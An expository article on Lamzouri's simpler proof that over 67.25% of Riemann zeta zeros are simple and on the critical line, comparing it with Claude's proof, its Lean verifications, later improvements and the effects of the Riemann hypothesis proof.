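For two zeros on the line whose heights differ by 1, the weight is 0.8. For a difference of 10, it is 0.04. Under the Riemann hypothesis, leaving out the weight hardly changes the sum, because most of the sum comes from zeros much closer together than that. Without the hypothesis, terms might be very large and of either sign, so even a small change to each could change the total substantially. Lamzouri therefore needs an exact way to remove the weight.

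Write $z$ for the scaled difference between the two zeros. Then $1/w=1+\pi^2z^2/(\log T)^2$, and so

$$K(z)^2=w\cdot\left(1+\frac{\pi^2z^2}{(\log T)^2}\right)K(z)^2.$$

The theorem evaluates weighted sums of the Fourier transform of a test function. *More than 8/9 zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Cobeli and Zaharescu, 2026) states that the function must be real, even and integrable, vanish outside the interval from −1 to 1, and have no sudden jump or infinitely steep slope at 0. The theorem guarantees a small error only for a test function that stays fixed as $T$ grows. This guarantee doesn't cover the function one would like to use, whose transform is the expression after $w$, because that expression contains $\log T$ and so the function changes with $T$.

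Lamzouri gets around this by splitting the expression into two fixed functions. Let $Q$ be the convolution of the window with itself, which is the function called $g$ in Montgomery's method. Its Fourier transform is $K^2$. Differentiating a function multiplies its transform by $2\pi iz$, so the second derivative $Q''$ has the transform $-4\pi^2z^2K(z)^2$. This supplies the factor $z^2$, and

$$K(z)^2=w\cdot\left(\widehat Q(z)-\frac{\widehat{Q''}(z)}{4(\log T)^2}\right),$$

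where the hat stands for the Fourier transform. Now $\log T$ appears only as a number in front of the second term. One can apply the theorem once to $Q$ and once to $Q''$ and combine the results.

For $Q$, the weighted sum is about $C\cdot N(T)$, by the same calculation as in Montgomery's method. *Simple critical zeros and distinct zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Wang, 2026) gives the calculation in full. For $Q''$, the weighted sum is at most a fixed multiple of $N(T)$, so dividing it by $4(\log T)^2$ makes it negligible as $T$ grows. The sum without weights is therefore also $C\cdot N(T)$, up to a smaller error.

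The flat and Montgomery–Taylor windows both stop abruptly at $\pm1/2$, where the Montgomery–Taylor window still has height 0.83. As a result, $Q$ has a corner at 0, and $Q''$ is not an ordinary function there. Lamzouri therefore smooths the Montgomery–Taylor window so that it falls to zero within a short distance $\delta$ of each end, and rescales it to keep its integral at 1. The smoothed window's constant $C_\delta$ is slightly larger than 1.32750, but approaches that value as $\delta$ shrinks to 0.

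A steeper drop at the ends makes $Q''$ larger, so $\delta$ has to stay fixed while $T$ grows and can shrink only afterward. Cobeli and Zaharescu point out that taking the limits in this order avoids having to control a test function that changes with $T$.

### The two percentages

Putting the total into the first inequality and dividing by $N(T)$ gives, for each fixed $\delta$,

$$\frac{\text{simple zeros on the line up to }T}{N(T)}\;\ge\;2-C_\delta-o(1).$$

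As $\delta$ shrinks, the bound approaches $2-C=0.6725007$. Every actual window gives a slightly lower bound than the ideal one, but the bound stays above 0.6725 as long as the smoothing lowers it by less than 0.0000007. Lamzouri can therefore say "more than 67.25%".

The inequality for distinct elements gives $\frac{3-C}2=0.83625$ in the same way, so at least 83.62% of the zeros are distinct.

The percentages are limits as $T$ grows, so they give little information about any particular height. In the form of the pair correlation theorem that Lamzouri uses, the relative error is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{\log T}$. This bound tends to zero very slowly. At $T=10^{12}$, $1/\sqrt{\log T}$ is still about 0.19. Lamzouri also counts zeros from height 0 to $T$, while Claude's main theorem counts them from $T$ to $2T$. This doesn't affect the result because the pair correlation theorem holds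 for either range, as Goldston and Suriajaya note.

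## What the second proof simplifies and what it adds

Claude's matrix $G$ and Lamzouri's function $F$ are two versions of the same object. Cobeli and Zaharescu show this by turning $F$ into an operator, which acts on functions as a matrix acts on vectors. The Claude paper uses three facts about $G$, concerning its trace, sum of squares and positive eigenvalues, and all three also hold for this operator. Lamzouri's coefficients $\alpha_j$ are the diagonal entries of the operator in his basis, and his use of Bessel's inequality amounts to dropping the squares of all the other entries.

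The two proofs also share their main idea, which Anthropic describes as treating the entire space at once, including both its positive and negative directions. Lamzouri does this by measuring the length of $F$ as a whole instead of trying to make each pair of zeros contribute a positive term.

| | Claude paper | Lamzouri |
|---|---|---|
| What represents a zero | a list of about $N$ sampled values | a wave on the window's interval |
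| What combines all the zeros | the matrix $G$ | the function $F$ |
| Where off-line pairs come in | the count of positive eigenvalues of $Q$ | the space $U$, where each $g_z$ offsets its $h_z$ |
| Tools for the inequality | eigenvalues and a trace inequality | Parseval's theorem and Bessel's inequality |
| Link to the pair correlation sum | approximate, with errors to estimate | exact at every height |
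| Size of that sum | a calculation from the primes | a citation, after removing the weight |

### How much of the saving is real

Lamzouri simplifies the proof by never sampling his waves. The inner product of two waves is therefore exactly a value of the kernel. He has no errors to control near the ends of the range and doesn't need a separate matrix for distant zeros.

The last row of the table differs from the others because Lamzouri replaces the calculation from the primes, the longest part of the Claude paper, with a published theorem and a short argument that removes the weight. Alpöge and Furman say that the published sum is the same as theirs "up to the choice of smoothing", but that difference matters in a proof, so they evaluate the sum for their own matrix. A fair comparison of length would either add the proof of the pair correlation theorem to Lamzouri's paper or leave the prime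 calculation out of the Claude paper.

Cobeli and Zaharescu's version helps separate the effect of the two savings from that of changing the inequality. They keep Claude's split into $P$ and $Q$ and count of positive eigenvalues, but apply both to Lamzouri's waves. Their matrix-style inequality then takes only a few lines to prove, so the eigenvalues were probably not the main obstacle for readers of the Claude paper. Most of that paper's technical work came from sampling and the primes.

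Alpöge and Furman's longer proof has some advantages. It does not need the theorem of Korobov and Vinogradov, on which the result Lamzouri cites depends. Its error term also shrinks faster, like $\log\log T/\log T$ rather than $1/\sqrt{\log T}$. At $T=10^{100}$ these are about 0.024 and 0.066, not counting constant factors, which neither proof gives explicitly.

The Claude paper also covers Dirichlet L-functions. When Alpöge and Furman average over a large family of them, the proportion of zeros that are simple and on the line rises to at least 81.1%, but they omit the details of the proof. Lamzouri's inequality holds for any symmetric collection of points, so it would also apply to L-functions, given a matching pair correlation formula.

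### Why both stop at 67.25%

Both proofs give the bound $2-C$, where $C$ depends only on the window. Choosing the best window is therefore the same minimisation problem in both. Its solution is the Montgomery–Taylor window, so the simpler proof gives the same best bound.

The same information might still yield a stronger result. Both inequalities are exact when the zeros are far apart, but the actual zeros have neighbours, and pairs of neighbouring zeros on the line make positive contributions that neither proof uses. Later improvements come from these contributions. The Claude paper includes a limit on how far such improvements could go, which Easley established and Stephen McAleer sharpened.

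The limit applies to any rule that gives a lower bound for the proportion of simple zeros on the line, uses only the number of zeros and pair correlation sums for windows of this width, and is correct for every symmetric arrangement of points. Lamzouri's inequality is such a rule. The argument for the limit uses a random arrangement of points that repeats after 256 typical gaps. Its pair statistics match almost perfectly those that Montgomery's theorem gives for the zeros, but on average only 68.18% of its points are simple and on the line. No valid rule can give a higher bound for this arrangement, and the quantities the rule uses would not distinguish the arrangement from the zeros. The ceiling is therefore about 0.682 for any reasonably smooth window.

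Knausgård obtained a limit of 68.185% from the same construction, with a separately computed arrangement. That leaves less than one percentage point to gain over 67.25%. The limit applies only to what can be proved from this information, and the true proportion can be higher.

### The average of the two proportions

Lamzouri's first new estimate is that the proportion of zeros that are simple, anywhere in the strip, and the proportion that lie on the line, whatever their multiplicity, average at least 83.62%.

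The proof uses the same three ranges of coefficients as before. The collection has $n$ simple real elements, $r$ distinct multiple real elements and $k$ conjugate pairs, of which $p$ consist of simple elements and $q$ of multiple ones. It therefore has $n+2p$ simple elements and at least $n+2r$ real elements, and these two numbers add up to at least $2(n+r+p)$.

- In $U$, a pair of multiple elements contributes at least 4 to the sum of the coefficients, so this sum is at least $2r+2p+4q$. The squares add up to at least $4\sum_U\alpha_j-4(r+p+q)$, and therefore to at least $3\sum_U\alpha_j-2r-2p$.
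- In the $n$ directions that extend $U$ to $V$, the coefficients add up to at most $n$. The earlier estimate $2\sum\alpha_j-n$ is therefore at least $3\sum\alpha_j-2n$.
- In the remaining directions, $\alpha_j$ is zero or negative, so $\alpha_j^2\ge3\alpha_j$.

Adding these up gives

$$2(n+r+p)\;\ge\;3|Z|-\sum_{z,s\in Z}K(z-s)^2.$$

For the zeros, the right side is about $(3-C)N(T)$. The two proportions therefore add up to at least 1.6725, so their average is at least 0.83625.

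Both bounds in the Claude paper follow from this inequality. The number of distinct elements is at least $n+r+p$, which gives 83.62% for distinct zeros. Since $|Z|\ge n+2r+2p$, the left side is at most $|Z|+n$, so $n\ge2|Z|-\sum K^2$, which gives 67.25%.

The average estimate also follows easily from the Claude paper's argument, though Lamzouri is right that the paper neither states nor proves it. In Lamzouri's notation, the rank–trace inequality implies $3n+4(r+k)\ge(4-C)N$. Alpöge and Furman subtract $n+2(r+k)\le N$ to bound the number of distinct zeros. But an off-line pair of multiple zeros accounts for at least four zeros, so $n+2(r+k)+2q\le N$ also holds. Subtracting this instead gives $2(n+r+p)\ge(3-C)N$.

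### Rigidity

The average estimate rules out many situations that the 67.25% theorem allows. For example, the theorem alone allows 32.75% of the zeros to be both multiple and off the line. The proportion of simple zeros and the proportion on the line would then both be 67.25%, so their average would be lower than the estimate allows.

One can think of the 32.75 percentage points as a budget for exceptions. The share of multiple zeros and the share of zeros off the line must together fit within it. If only 67.25% of the zeros are simple, the multiple zeros use up the whole budget and 100% of the zeros are on the line. If only 67.25% are on the line, 100% are simple. This is the rigidity in the result: one proportion can be as low as 67.25% only if the other is 100%. (As before, 100% allows exceptions whose share tends to zero.)

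The six-zero example shows both extremes. With four simple zeros and a double zero on the line, 4/6 of the zeros are simple and all six are on the line. If an off-line pair extremely close to the line replaces the double zero, all six are simple and 4/6 are on the line. The average is 5/6 either way, as the bound requires for $C=4/3$.

A zero that is both multiple and off the line counts twice toward the 32.75% limit, so at most half that share, or about 16.4% of the zeros, can be both. If some positive share of the zeros are both, the share that are simple and on the line must exceed 67.25% by at least that amount.

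### Zeros that are neither simple nor on the line

Lamzouri's other new estimate lowers that 16.4% to 11.24%, so at least 88.76% of the zeros are simple, on the line, or both.

The proof changes one step. In $U$, Lamzouri had used $(\alpha-2)^2\ge0$, which is an equality when the coefficient $\alpha$ is 2, as it is for an isolated double zero. But $\alpha$ is about 4 for an isolated off-line pair of double zeros very close to the line. To give such pairs more weight, he replaces 2 with a larger number $t$ and uses $\alpha^2\ge2t\alpha-t^2$.

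Let $B$ be the number of elements that are neither simple nor real, counted with multiplicity. Cobeli and Zaharescu arrange the calculation more simply than Lamzouri does. In terms of the three ranges, the sum of squares is at least

$$2t|Z|-(2t-1)n-t^2(r+k).$$

Each pair of multiple elements uses up at least four elements, so $|Z|\ge n+2(r+k)+B/2$. Using this to eliminate $r+k$ gives

$$\sum_{z,s\in Z}K(z-s)^2\;\ge\;\left(2t-\frac{t^2}{2}\right)|Z|+\left(1-2t+\frac{t^2}{2}\right)n+\frac{t^2}{4}B.$$

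The unknown number $n$ drops out if $2t-t^2/2=1$, that is, if $t^2-4t+2=0$. The larger solution is $t=2+\sqrt2$, about 3.41. It makes the coefficient of $|Z|$ equal to 1 and the coefficient of $B$ equal to $\frac32+\sqrt2$, about 2.914. For the zeros, this means

$$\frac{B}{N(T)}\;\le\;\frac{C-1}{3/2+\sqrt2}+o(1)=0.1124+o(1).$$

Baluyot and colleagues have formulas for the same quantities that assume all the zeros lie in a vanishingly narrow strip around the line. With the Montgomery–Taylor value of $C$, these formulas give 0.83625 for the average and 0.89083 for the proportion of zeros that are simple or on the line. Lamzouri gets the same average without the strip assumption, but the other estimate is about 0.3 percentage points lower.

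The loss comes from the coefficient of $B$, which is 3 in the narrow strip. For example, suppose there are 32 simple zeros on the line and one pair of double zeros off the line but extremely close to it, and that all the zeros are far apart except the two in the pair. There are 36 zeros counted with multiplicity, and the pair correlation sum with the flat window is $32+16=48$. The narrow-strip formula gives $B\le(48-36)/3=4$, which is exact. Lamzouri's formula gives $B\le12/2.914$, or about 4.12. He uses a single value of $t$ for both the directions with coefficient 2 and those with coefficient 4, and it is not exact for either. Cobeli and Zaharescu have since raised the bound to slightly above 8/9.

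### Two kinds of computer check

AxiomProver, an AI system from the startup Axiom Math, also produced Lean proofs of Lamzouri's results. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), researchers give the system a problem in ordinary language, and it translates the problem into Lean and develops a proof. An appendix to Lamzouri's paper says that AxiomProver did this autonomously for his results.

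The first of the two certificates proves, with no assumptions, the inequalities about symmetric collections of points. The second proves the theorem about zeros, including both new estimates, but assumes two published results: the pair correlation formula of Baluyot and colleagues and the standard approximation $N(T)\approx\frac{T}{2\pi}\log T$.

This is common practice at Axiom Math, whose publication list describes several other Lean proofs as "assuming existing literature". The list also includes a September 2026 proof, conditional on two stated results, of a conjecture about infinite series and products.

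The Lean proof that accompanies the Claude paper assumes no such results. It proves the analytic facts and two results from linear algebra that Mathlib lacked, von Neumann's trace inequality and Sylvester's law of inertia (the rule behind the count of positive directions). AxiomProver had a smaller task, partly because Lamzouri's inequality needs less machinery and partly because the second certificate leaves out the hardest analysis.

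The difference matters because a conditional certificate does not show whether its assumptions are correct. Garunkštis and Paliulionytė found a mistake in the pair correlation theorem. It did not affect the formula Lamzouri uses, but readers have to rely on the corrected published proof for that, since Lean checked only what follows from the formula. The Lean proof of Claude's argument fully checks the two bounds that both papers share, but does not cover Lamzouri's two new estimates.

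## What has been built on the new proof, and what the proof of the Riemann hypothesis overtakes

Lamzouri's inequality counts simple zeros on the critical line but doesn't measure the distances between them. Two simple zeros could be so close that, for many purposes, they would be as hard to handle as a double zero. A month after his new proof, Lamzouri (2026) showed in *Isolated Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function and Zeros of Linear Combinations* that most zeros have some space around them.

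### Isolated zeros

For a fixed $c>0$, a zero is $c$-isolated if every other zero, counted with multiplicity, is more than $c$ typical gaps away in height. Such a zero is always simple and on the line, because the copies of a multiple zero all have the same height, as do the two zeros of an off-line pair.

In 2024 Gonek and Sahay asked whether one could prove, for some fixed $c$, that infinitely many zeros are isolated. Nobody could prove this at the time without unproved assumptions. Lamzouri proves that at least 65.52% of the zeros are isolated for some small $c$, whose value he does not work out, and at least 50.87% for $c=1/6$.

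The proof keeps the waves and nested spaces of his first paper and adds one observation: two very close zeros act almost like a double zero. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the corresponding real points, their waves are nearly equal, and the sum of the two waves has squared length

$$\|f_{y_1}+f_{y_2}\|^2=2+2K(y_2-y_1),$$

which is just under 4. For a true double point it would be exactly 4. Lamzouri therefore replaces the two waves by their sum and puts it in the space $U$, along with the waves of the multiple zeros. The two zeros now share one direction, with a coefficient of about 2, instead of having one direction each.

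He does this for every cluster of simple zeros on the line, splitting it into pairs, plus one triple if the number of zeros is odd. Only simple zeros well separated from all other simple zeros on the line keep their own direction. The rest of the argument is unchanged. For very small $c$, it gives the old bound of 67.25%, but now for the separated zeros alone.

A separated zero can still have a multiple zero or an off-line pair close by. Each of these can spoil at most one separated zero, because two separated zeros are too far apart to share such a neighbour. For $c=1/6$ Lamzouri simply subtracts one for each, and the bound becomes

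$$\frac52-\frac32C=0.50875.$$

This version works as long as $K$ is at least $5/6$ at a distance of $2c$, which allows $c$ up to 0.1696.

For very small $c$, Lamzouri avoids most of the loss. If a separated zero is extremely close to a multiple zero, its wave already lies almost in $U$ and adds about 1 to the coefficients there. The original proof discarded that contribution, but keeping it more than compensates for the spoiled zero. The same works for an off-line pair close to the line, though the overlap weakens as the pair moves away from the line. Lamzouri shows that the resulting loss is at most 0.2146 times each zero's distance from the line, measured in typical gaps.

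To bound the total loss, he uses Conrey's 1989 theorem, which implies that the distances from the line to all the zeros on its right add up to at most $0.0806\,N(T)$ typical gaps. The loss is then at most $0.2146\times0.0806=0.0173$, which leaves at least $0.6725-0.0173=0.6552$. Conrey's theorem relies on a mollifier, an older technique that neither proof of the 67.25% bound needed. Lamzouri thinks a better mollifier or window would raise the 0.6552 a little.

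### Runs of gaps

An isolated zero lies between two consecutive gaps longer than $c$. Gonek and Sahay also asked how often three or more such gaps occur in a row. Lamzouri worked on this question, and so did Angón, Ross and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Unconditional Bounds for Two, Three and Four Consecutive Moderate Gaps between Zeros*, combines Claude's matrices with Lamzouri's waves to get bounds for gaps at least a quarter as long as the typical one. The table gives the share of positions at which such a run starts.

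| Gaps in a row | Minimum gap in Lamzouri's result | Share, at least | Share with minimum gap 1/4 (Angón and colleagues), at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1696 | 50.87% | 34.50% |
| 3 | 0.1458 | 34.50% | 18.12% |
| 4 | 0.1299 | 18.12% | 1.75% |
| 5 | 0.1182 | 1.75% | nothing |

The same percentages appear in both columns, one row apart, because Lamzouri's bound for $k$ gaps in a row is $1-\frac{k+1}2(C-1)$ and that of Angón and colleagues is $1-\frac{k+2}2(C-1)$. Neither result implies the other, since Lamzouri's shares are higher but the gaps of Angón and colleagues are longer.

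Lamzouri says the other group worked with the help of AI. He ends the acknowledgements of his own paper by stating that it contains no text or ideas generated by AI.

### Zeros of combinations of L-functions

Isolated zeros have a use outside the zeta function. Take two different primitive Dirichlet L-functions $L_1$ and $L_2$ whose periodic coefficients have the same period and the same parity (both even or both odd), and form

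$$F(s)=b_1e^{i\theta_1}L_1(s)+b_2e^{i\theta_2}L_2(s).$$

Here $b_1$ and $b_2$ are nonzero real numbers, and the fixed angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ make both terms satisfy the same functional equation. The Davenport–Heilbronn function, which Claude's agents used as a control, has this form, so $F$ can have zeros off the line. Montgomery nevertheless conjectured that 100% of the zeros of $F$ are on the line, meaning that the share of zeros off it tends to zero.

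Selberg proved in 1998 that a positive proportion of the zeros are on the critical line. Dousselin refined Selberg's method and calculated the constant for two L-functions as $7.38\times10^{-9}$, or about one zero in 135 million. Lamzouri raises this to 31%, counting zeros of odd multiplicity on the line.

The method comes from a 1995 paper by Bombieri and Hejhal. By another theorem of Selberg's, the logarithms of $|L_1|$ and $|L_2|$ at a random height on the critical line behave like two independent normal variables whose spread grows very slowly with the height. So at almost every height, one function is much larger than the other. The larger function usually stays larger over a stretch of many typical gaps between zeros, except very close to its own zeros.

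Suppose $L_1$ is the larger one and has an isolated zero in that stretch. After multiplication by a suitable factor, both terms of $F$ are real on the critical line, and the $L_1$ term changes sign at its zero. Because the zero is isolated, each side of it has a nearby point where $L_1$ is still much larger than $L_2$. At those two points $F$ has the sign of its $L_1$ term, so $F$ changes sign between them and has a zero there. If the zeros of $L_1$ are too close together, there may be no such point between them, and the argument fails.

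Lamzouri's bound for isolated zeros also holds for Dirichlet L-functions, so at most 34.48% of the zeros of $L_1$ are not isolated, and the same goes for $L_2$. In the worst case all the bad zeros of $L_1$ lie where $L_1$ is larger and all those of $L_2$ lie where $L_2$ is larger. Both shares are then lost, which leaves

$$1-2\times0.3448=0.3104.$$

Bombieri and Hejhal had obtained 34.5% by assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which puts all the zeros of Dirichlet L-functions on the critical line. The same subtraction gives their figure when 67.25% replaces 65.52%. The difference between 31% and 34.5% comes from not knowing where the zeros of $L_1$ and $L_2$ are.

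### Short intervals

The theorems so far concern all the zeros up to a large height. Wang applied Lamzouri's inequality to the zeros between $T$ and $T+T^\theta$, where $\theta$ is less than 1, so that the interval is a vanishing fraction of the height. The inequality itself needs no change, but the pair correlation sum needs a new calculation. Averaging over a shorter interval cancels fewer of the cross terms between primes, so the window can only have a width of about $\theta$, which raises $C$. For the best window of that width,

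$$C_\theta=\frac\theta2+\frac1{\sqrt2}\cot\frac\theta{\sqrt2}.$$

The proportion of zeros in the interval that are simple and on the line is at least $2-C_\theta$. This bound is 41.9% for $\theta=3/4$ and falls to zero at $\theta=0.5501$. Steuding had proved in 2002 that some positive proportion exists for $\theta$ down to 0.552, a slightly smaller range.

Wang gets a positive proportion of distinct zeros for every $\theta$ above 0, for example 24.58% at $\theta=1/4$. The ordinary bound $(3-C_\theta)/2$ would be negative at $\theta=1/4$, where $C_\theta$ is about 4. Wang replaces it with a family of inequalities, one for each whole number $q$, that treat zeros of multiplicity up to $q$ differently from the rest. The best choice is about $q=4$ when $C_\theta$ is near 4, and $q=1$ gives Lamzouri's version. Wang used AI tools to explore proof strategies and calculations.

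### What neighbouring zeros use up

Neither original proof uses the positive terms that neighbouring zeros on the line add to the pair correlation sum. These terms cannot all be negligible, because there are $N(T)$ zeros on a stretch about $N(T)$ typical gaps long. The total is fixed, so the more neighbouring zeros contribute, the less multiple zeros can. Several mathematicians set out to measure this effect.

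The first improvement, in Wang's *Proportions of the Non-Trivial Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function* (2026), raised the 67.25% bound by 0.0000067 of a percentage point. Wang cut the line into cells 3.72 typical gaps long and grouped the simple zeros in each cell into threes. If the gaps within a group are $u$ and $v$, the Montgomery–Taylor kernel cannot be zero at all of $u$, $v$ and $u+v$, so each group adds at least a fixed amount, which is less than a millionth. (With the flat window, three zeros one gap apart would add nothing.) Wang used ChatGPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to find the extra term in the inequality and carry out the ideas of the proof, then checked, corrected and rewrote the result.

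Cobeli and Zaharescu looked at seven consecutive zeros instead of three. They wanted to show that, for any arrangement of the six gaps between them, a weighted sum of the $K^2$ terms plus a small multiple of the total length is at least 0.044. They handled the very short gaps and the very long arrangements by hand. A program then divided the remaining six-dimensional region into boxes and calculated a guaranteed lower bound on each one. If the bound for a box was too weak, the program cut the box in half and calculated a bound for each half. It processed 252,035 boxes in under a minute and left none unresolved.

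They also changed the window by adding three small cosine terms to the Montgomery–Taylor window. This raises $C$ from 1.3275 to 1.3313, which by itself would make the bound worse, but the contribution from neighbours now lowers the effective value by about 0.0133, more than offsetting the increase. These changes raised Lamzouri's bound for zeros that are simple or on the line from 88.76% to 88.893%, just past $8/9$. They calculated in SageMath, a mathematics program, and mention no use of AI.

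Knausgård pushed the same idea further, and calls the work an experiment in AI-assisted mathematical research. The largest gain is for distinct zeros. Two zeros with multiplicities $d$ and $d'$ add $2dd'K^2$ to the sum, so a double zero contributes twice as much to the pair's term as a simple zero in the same place. His inequality for seven consecutive zeros takes this into account. He also chose the window to increase the contribution from neighbouring zeros. Without that contribution, the window gives $(3-C)/2 = 83.36\%$, less than the 83.62% in both original proofs, but the neighbours add 0.54 percentage points and bring the bound to 83.90%.

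For zeros that are simple and on the line, the bookkeeping is short. Suppose one can prove that the neighbours of $n$ simple zeros on a stretch of length $N$ add at least $xn-bN$ to the pair correlation sum. Putting this into Lamzouri's inequality gives $n\ge(2-C)N+xn-bN$, and therefore

$$\frac nN\;\ge\;\frac{2-C-b}{1-x}.$$

Setting $x=b=0$ gives the old bound. Knausgård gets $x=0.008722$ and $b=0.004389$ from eight consecutive zeros and uses a window with $C$ of about 1.3279, which gives 67.353%. He also obtains 88.931% for zeros that are simple or on the line, and 83.67% for the average of the two proportions.

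The bounds come with Lean proofs that include the analysis but use three axioms beyond the usual ones. Each axiom states that a search program, like the one for the boxes above, returned "true". Lean did not check these runs, so a reader has to either trust the computations or repeat them. The Lean proof of Claude's theorem does not rely on any unchecked computation of this kind.

Many others were working on the same number. Knausgård lists about a dozen competing values between 67.300% and 67.3492%. None has been refereed, he has verified none of them, and one appears only in a draft contribution to a public code repository. He also mentions a report of 79.62%, which is described in the report itself as a candidate with an unverified analytic part. The other gains are small even compared with the general ceiling of about 68.2%. With Knausgård's own window, no lower bound on the neighbours'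 contribution could give more than 67.383%.

### After the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, which removed the difficulty that both proofs of the 67.25% bound were designed to overcome. The zeta function has no pairs of zeros off the critical line, so Montgomery's 1973 argument works as he wrote it.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that every zero is on the line, so the earlier bounds for the proportion of zeros on the line are now obsolete. So are the bounds for the proportion of zeros that are simple or on the line, including Lamzouri's 88.76%, the $8/9$ of Cobeli and Zaharescu, and Knausgård's 88.93%.

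Lamzouri's estimate for the average of the two proportions now gives only Montgomery and Taylor's old bound of 67.25% for simple zeros, which is one of the two extreme cases in his rigidity result.

Whether all the zeros are simple is still open, but earlier results about simple zeros that assumed the hypothesis now hold unconditionally. Under that assumption, Bui and Heath-Brown showed in 2013 that at least $19/27$, or 70.37%, of the zeros are simple, and Chirre, Gonçalves and de Laat showed in 2020 that at least 84.77% are distinct. Both figures are higher than anything the unconditional method had reached by October, so they supersede the efforts to improve the third and fourth decimal places of 67.3%. Xu (2026) has since raised the two bounds to 71.27% and 85.36% in *Simple Zeros of the Riemann Zeta-Function*.

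The bounds for isolated zeros also improve. For very small $c$, the only loss in Lamzouri's inequality came from zeros off the line. Without that loss, the share of isolated zeros gets arbitrarily close to 67.25% as $c$ approaches 0.

For larger $c$, a direct argument in Montgomery's style now does better than the one with clusters. Each zero paired with itself adds 1 to the pair correlation sum. A zero with a neighbour within $c$ typical gaps adds at least $K(c)^2$ more. The whole sum is about $1.3275\,N(T)$, so the share of zeros with such a neighbour is at most

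$$\frac{C-1}{K(c)^2}=\frac{0.3275}{K(c)^2}.$$

At $c=1/6$, $K(c)^2$ is 0.918, so at most 35.7% of the zeros have a neighbour that close and at least 64.3% are isolated. The earlier lower bound was 50.87%. At $c=1/3$, at least 53.5% are isolated. The bounds for runs of gaps rise in the same way, because each short gap accounts for two ordered pairs. With a minimum gap of a quarter, at most 19.9% of gaps are too short, so at least 60.2% of positions start a run of two long gaps, 40.3% a run of three and 20.4% a run of four. The corresponding bounds from Angón and colleagues were 34.5%, 18.1% and 1.75%.

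The next table compares the figures. Its middle column lists the highest unconditional bounds described above, from before the hypothesis was proved.

| Zeros of the zeta function | Before the proof, at least | After it, at least |
|---|---|---|
| On the line | 67.35% | all |
| Simple or on the line | 88.93% | all |
| Simple and on the line | 67.35% | 71.27% |
| Distinct | 83.90% | 85.36% |
| Isolated, for some small distance | 65.52% | 67.25%, as a limit |
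| Isolated by 1/6 of a typical gap | 50.87% | 64.3% |
| Simple and on the line, between $T$ and $T+T^{3/4}$ | 41.9% | 41.9% |

The last row does not change because Montgomery's method under the hypothesis gives the same $2-C_\theta$, but the bound now concerns only whether the zeros are simple.

Durkan and Pearce-Crump showed in October, assuming the hypothesis, that infinitely many gaps are more than 3.63 times the typical gap. Their result no longer depends on that assumption.

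The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not change the 31% bound for combinations of L-functions. It concerns only the zeta function, whereas Bombieri and Hejhal's 34.5% needs the generalised hypothesis for $L_1$ and $L_2$. Xu, who cites Alpöge's proof, still treats the generalised hypothesis as an assumption. The methods of Claude and Lamzouri are therefore now most useful for Dirichlet L-functions. For a single such function, the November proof implies neither the 67.25% bound for zeros that are simple and on the line nor Lamzouri's 65.52% for isolated zeros.

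### How many zeros are simple

Xu's paper brings together two methods that mathematicians had developed separately, and both now apply without any assumption. One is Montgomery's. He averaged over all pairs of zeros, but Xu applies the same idea to one zero at a time. Take a zero $\rho$ of multiplicity $m$ and add up the flat window's $K^2$ over its distances to all the zeros. The zero itself contributes $m$ and the others contribute at least 0. The explicit formula turns the sum into one over primes, so that, up to a small error,

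$$m\;\le\;\sum_{\gamma'}K(u)^2\;=\;1-2\operatorname{Re}J(\rho),$$

where $J(\rho)$ is a weighted sum of $\Lambda(n)/n^\rho$ over prime powers $n$ up to about $T$. If $\rho$ is a multiple zero, the left side is at least 2, so the real part of $J(\rho)$ is at most $-\frac12$.

That is unusually low. Over all the zeros, $J$ has mean $-\frac16$ and variance $\frac1{18}$, so at a multiple zero it is at least $\frac13$ below its mean. By a standard inequality of Chebyshev's type, the share of zeros where this can happen is at most

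$$\frac{1/18}{1/18+(1/3)^2}=\frac13.$$

This is Montgomery's theorem again, with at least 2/3 of the zeros simple.

The other method goes back to Conrey, Ghosh and Gonek in 1998. At a multiple zero $\rho$, the derivative $\zeta'(\rho)$ is zero, and so is its product with any mollifier. With a good mollifier and suitable scaling, this product has mean $\frac{19}{24}$ and variance $\frac{19}{72}$ over all the zeros. By the same inequality, it can vanish for at most $\frac8{27}$ of them, so at least $\frac{19}{27}$ are simple.

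At a multiple zero, the product must vanish and $J$ must also be very low. The two quantities are correlated, so the second condition repeats some, but not all, of the information in the first. Xu combines them in one least-squares estimate. The simplest version gives 70.54%, and better kernels together with twelve mollifiers give 70.736%.

To do this, Xu needed the average of the product of the two quantities, which nobody had calculated. Mollifiers in this method have to be shorter than $T^{1/2}$, but $J$ includes primes almost up to $T$, and sums that long usually can't be evaluated. Here the long variable is in the numerator of the exponential sums and the short mollifier variable is in the denominator. The estimate depends only on the size of the denominator, so the average can be calculated.

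Xu also proves that no estimate using only these means, variances and correlations can exceed 70.7365%. The fourth moments of short sums over primes (the averages of their fourth powers) raise the bound past this limit to 70.94%, and correlations with products of several primes raise it to 71.27%.

The bound for distinct zeros needs a separate argument. If 71.27% of the zeros were simple and the rest were double, 85.63% would be distinct. Triple zeros would lower that percentage, because three entries in the list would count as one distinct zero. Xu limits how many zeros can have multiplicity three or more, and gets 85.36%.

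These results are far from the conjecture that every zero is simple. Montgomery's pair correlation conjecture, which predicts how the gaps between zeros are distributed at every scale, would imply that 100% of zeros are simple, though this would still allow exceptions. Nobody has found a multiple zero. As Knausgård notes, computers have counted the sign changes of the zeta function along the critical line up to height $3\times10^{12}$, and the number matches $N(T)$ exactly. A multiple zero would count at least twice in $N(T)$ but produce at most one sign change, so all the zeros up to that height are simple.

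## What the case shows about credit and understanding

Claude found the argument behind the 67.25% bound, but the argument used many older results, and Lamzouri's version is the clearest.

| Contribution | Who made it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding multiple zeros with a sum over pairs | Montgomery | 1973 |
| Counting the negative directions of Weil's form | Bombieri | 2000 |
| The total of the pair sum without the Riemann hypothesis | Aryan, then Baluyot, Goldston and colleagues | 2019 and 2023 |
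| The link between the pair sum and the critical line | Goldston, Suriajaya and colleagues | 2025 |
| The inequality that joins these | Claude, prompted by Sumner | August 2026 |
| Checking and condensing the proof | Alpöge and Furman | August 2026 |
| A direct inequality and two further bounds | Lamzouri | September 2026 |

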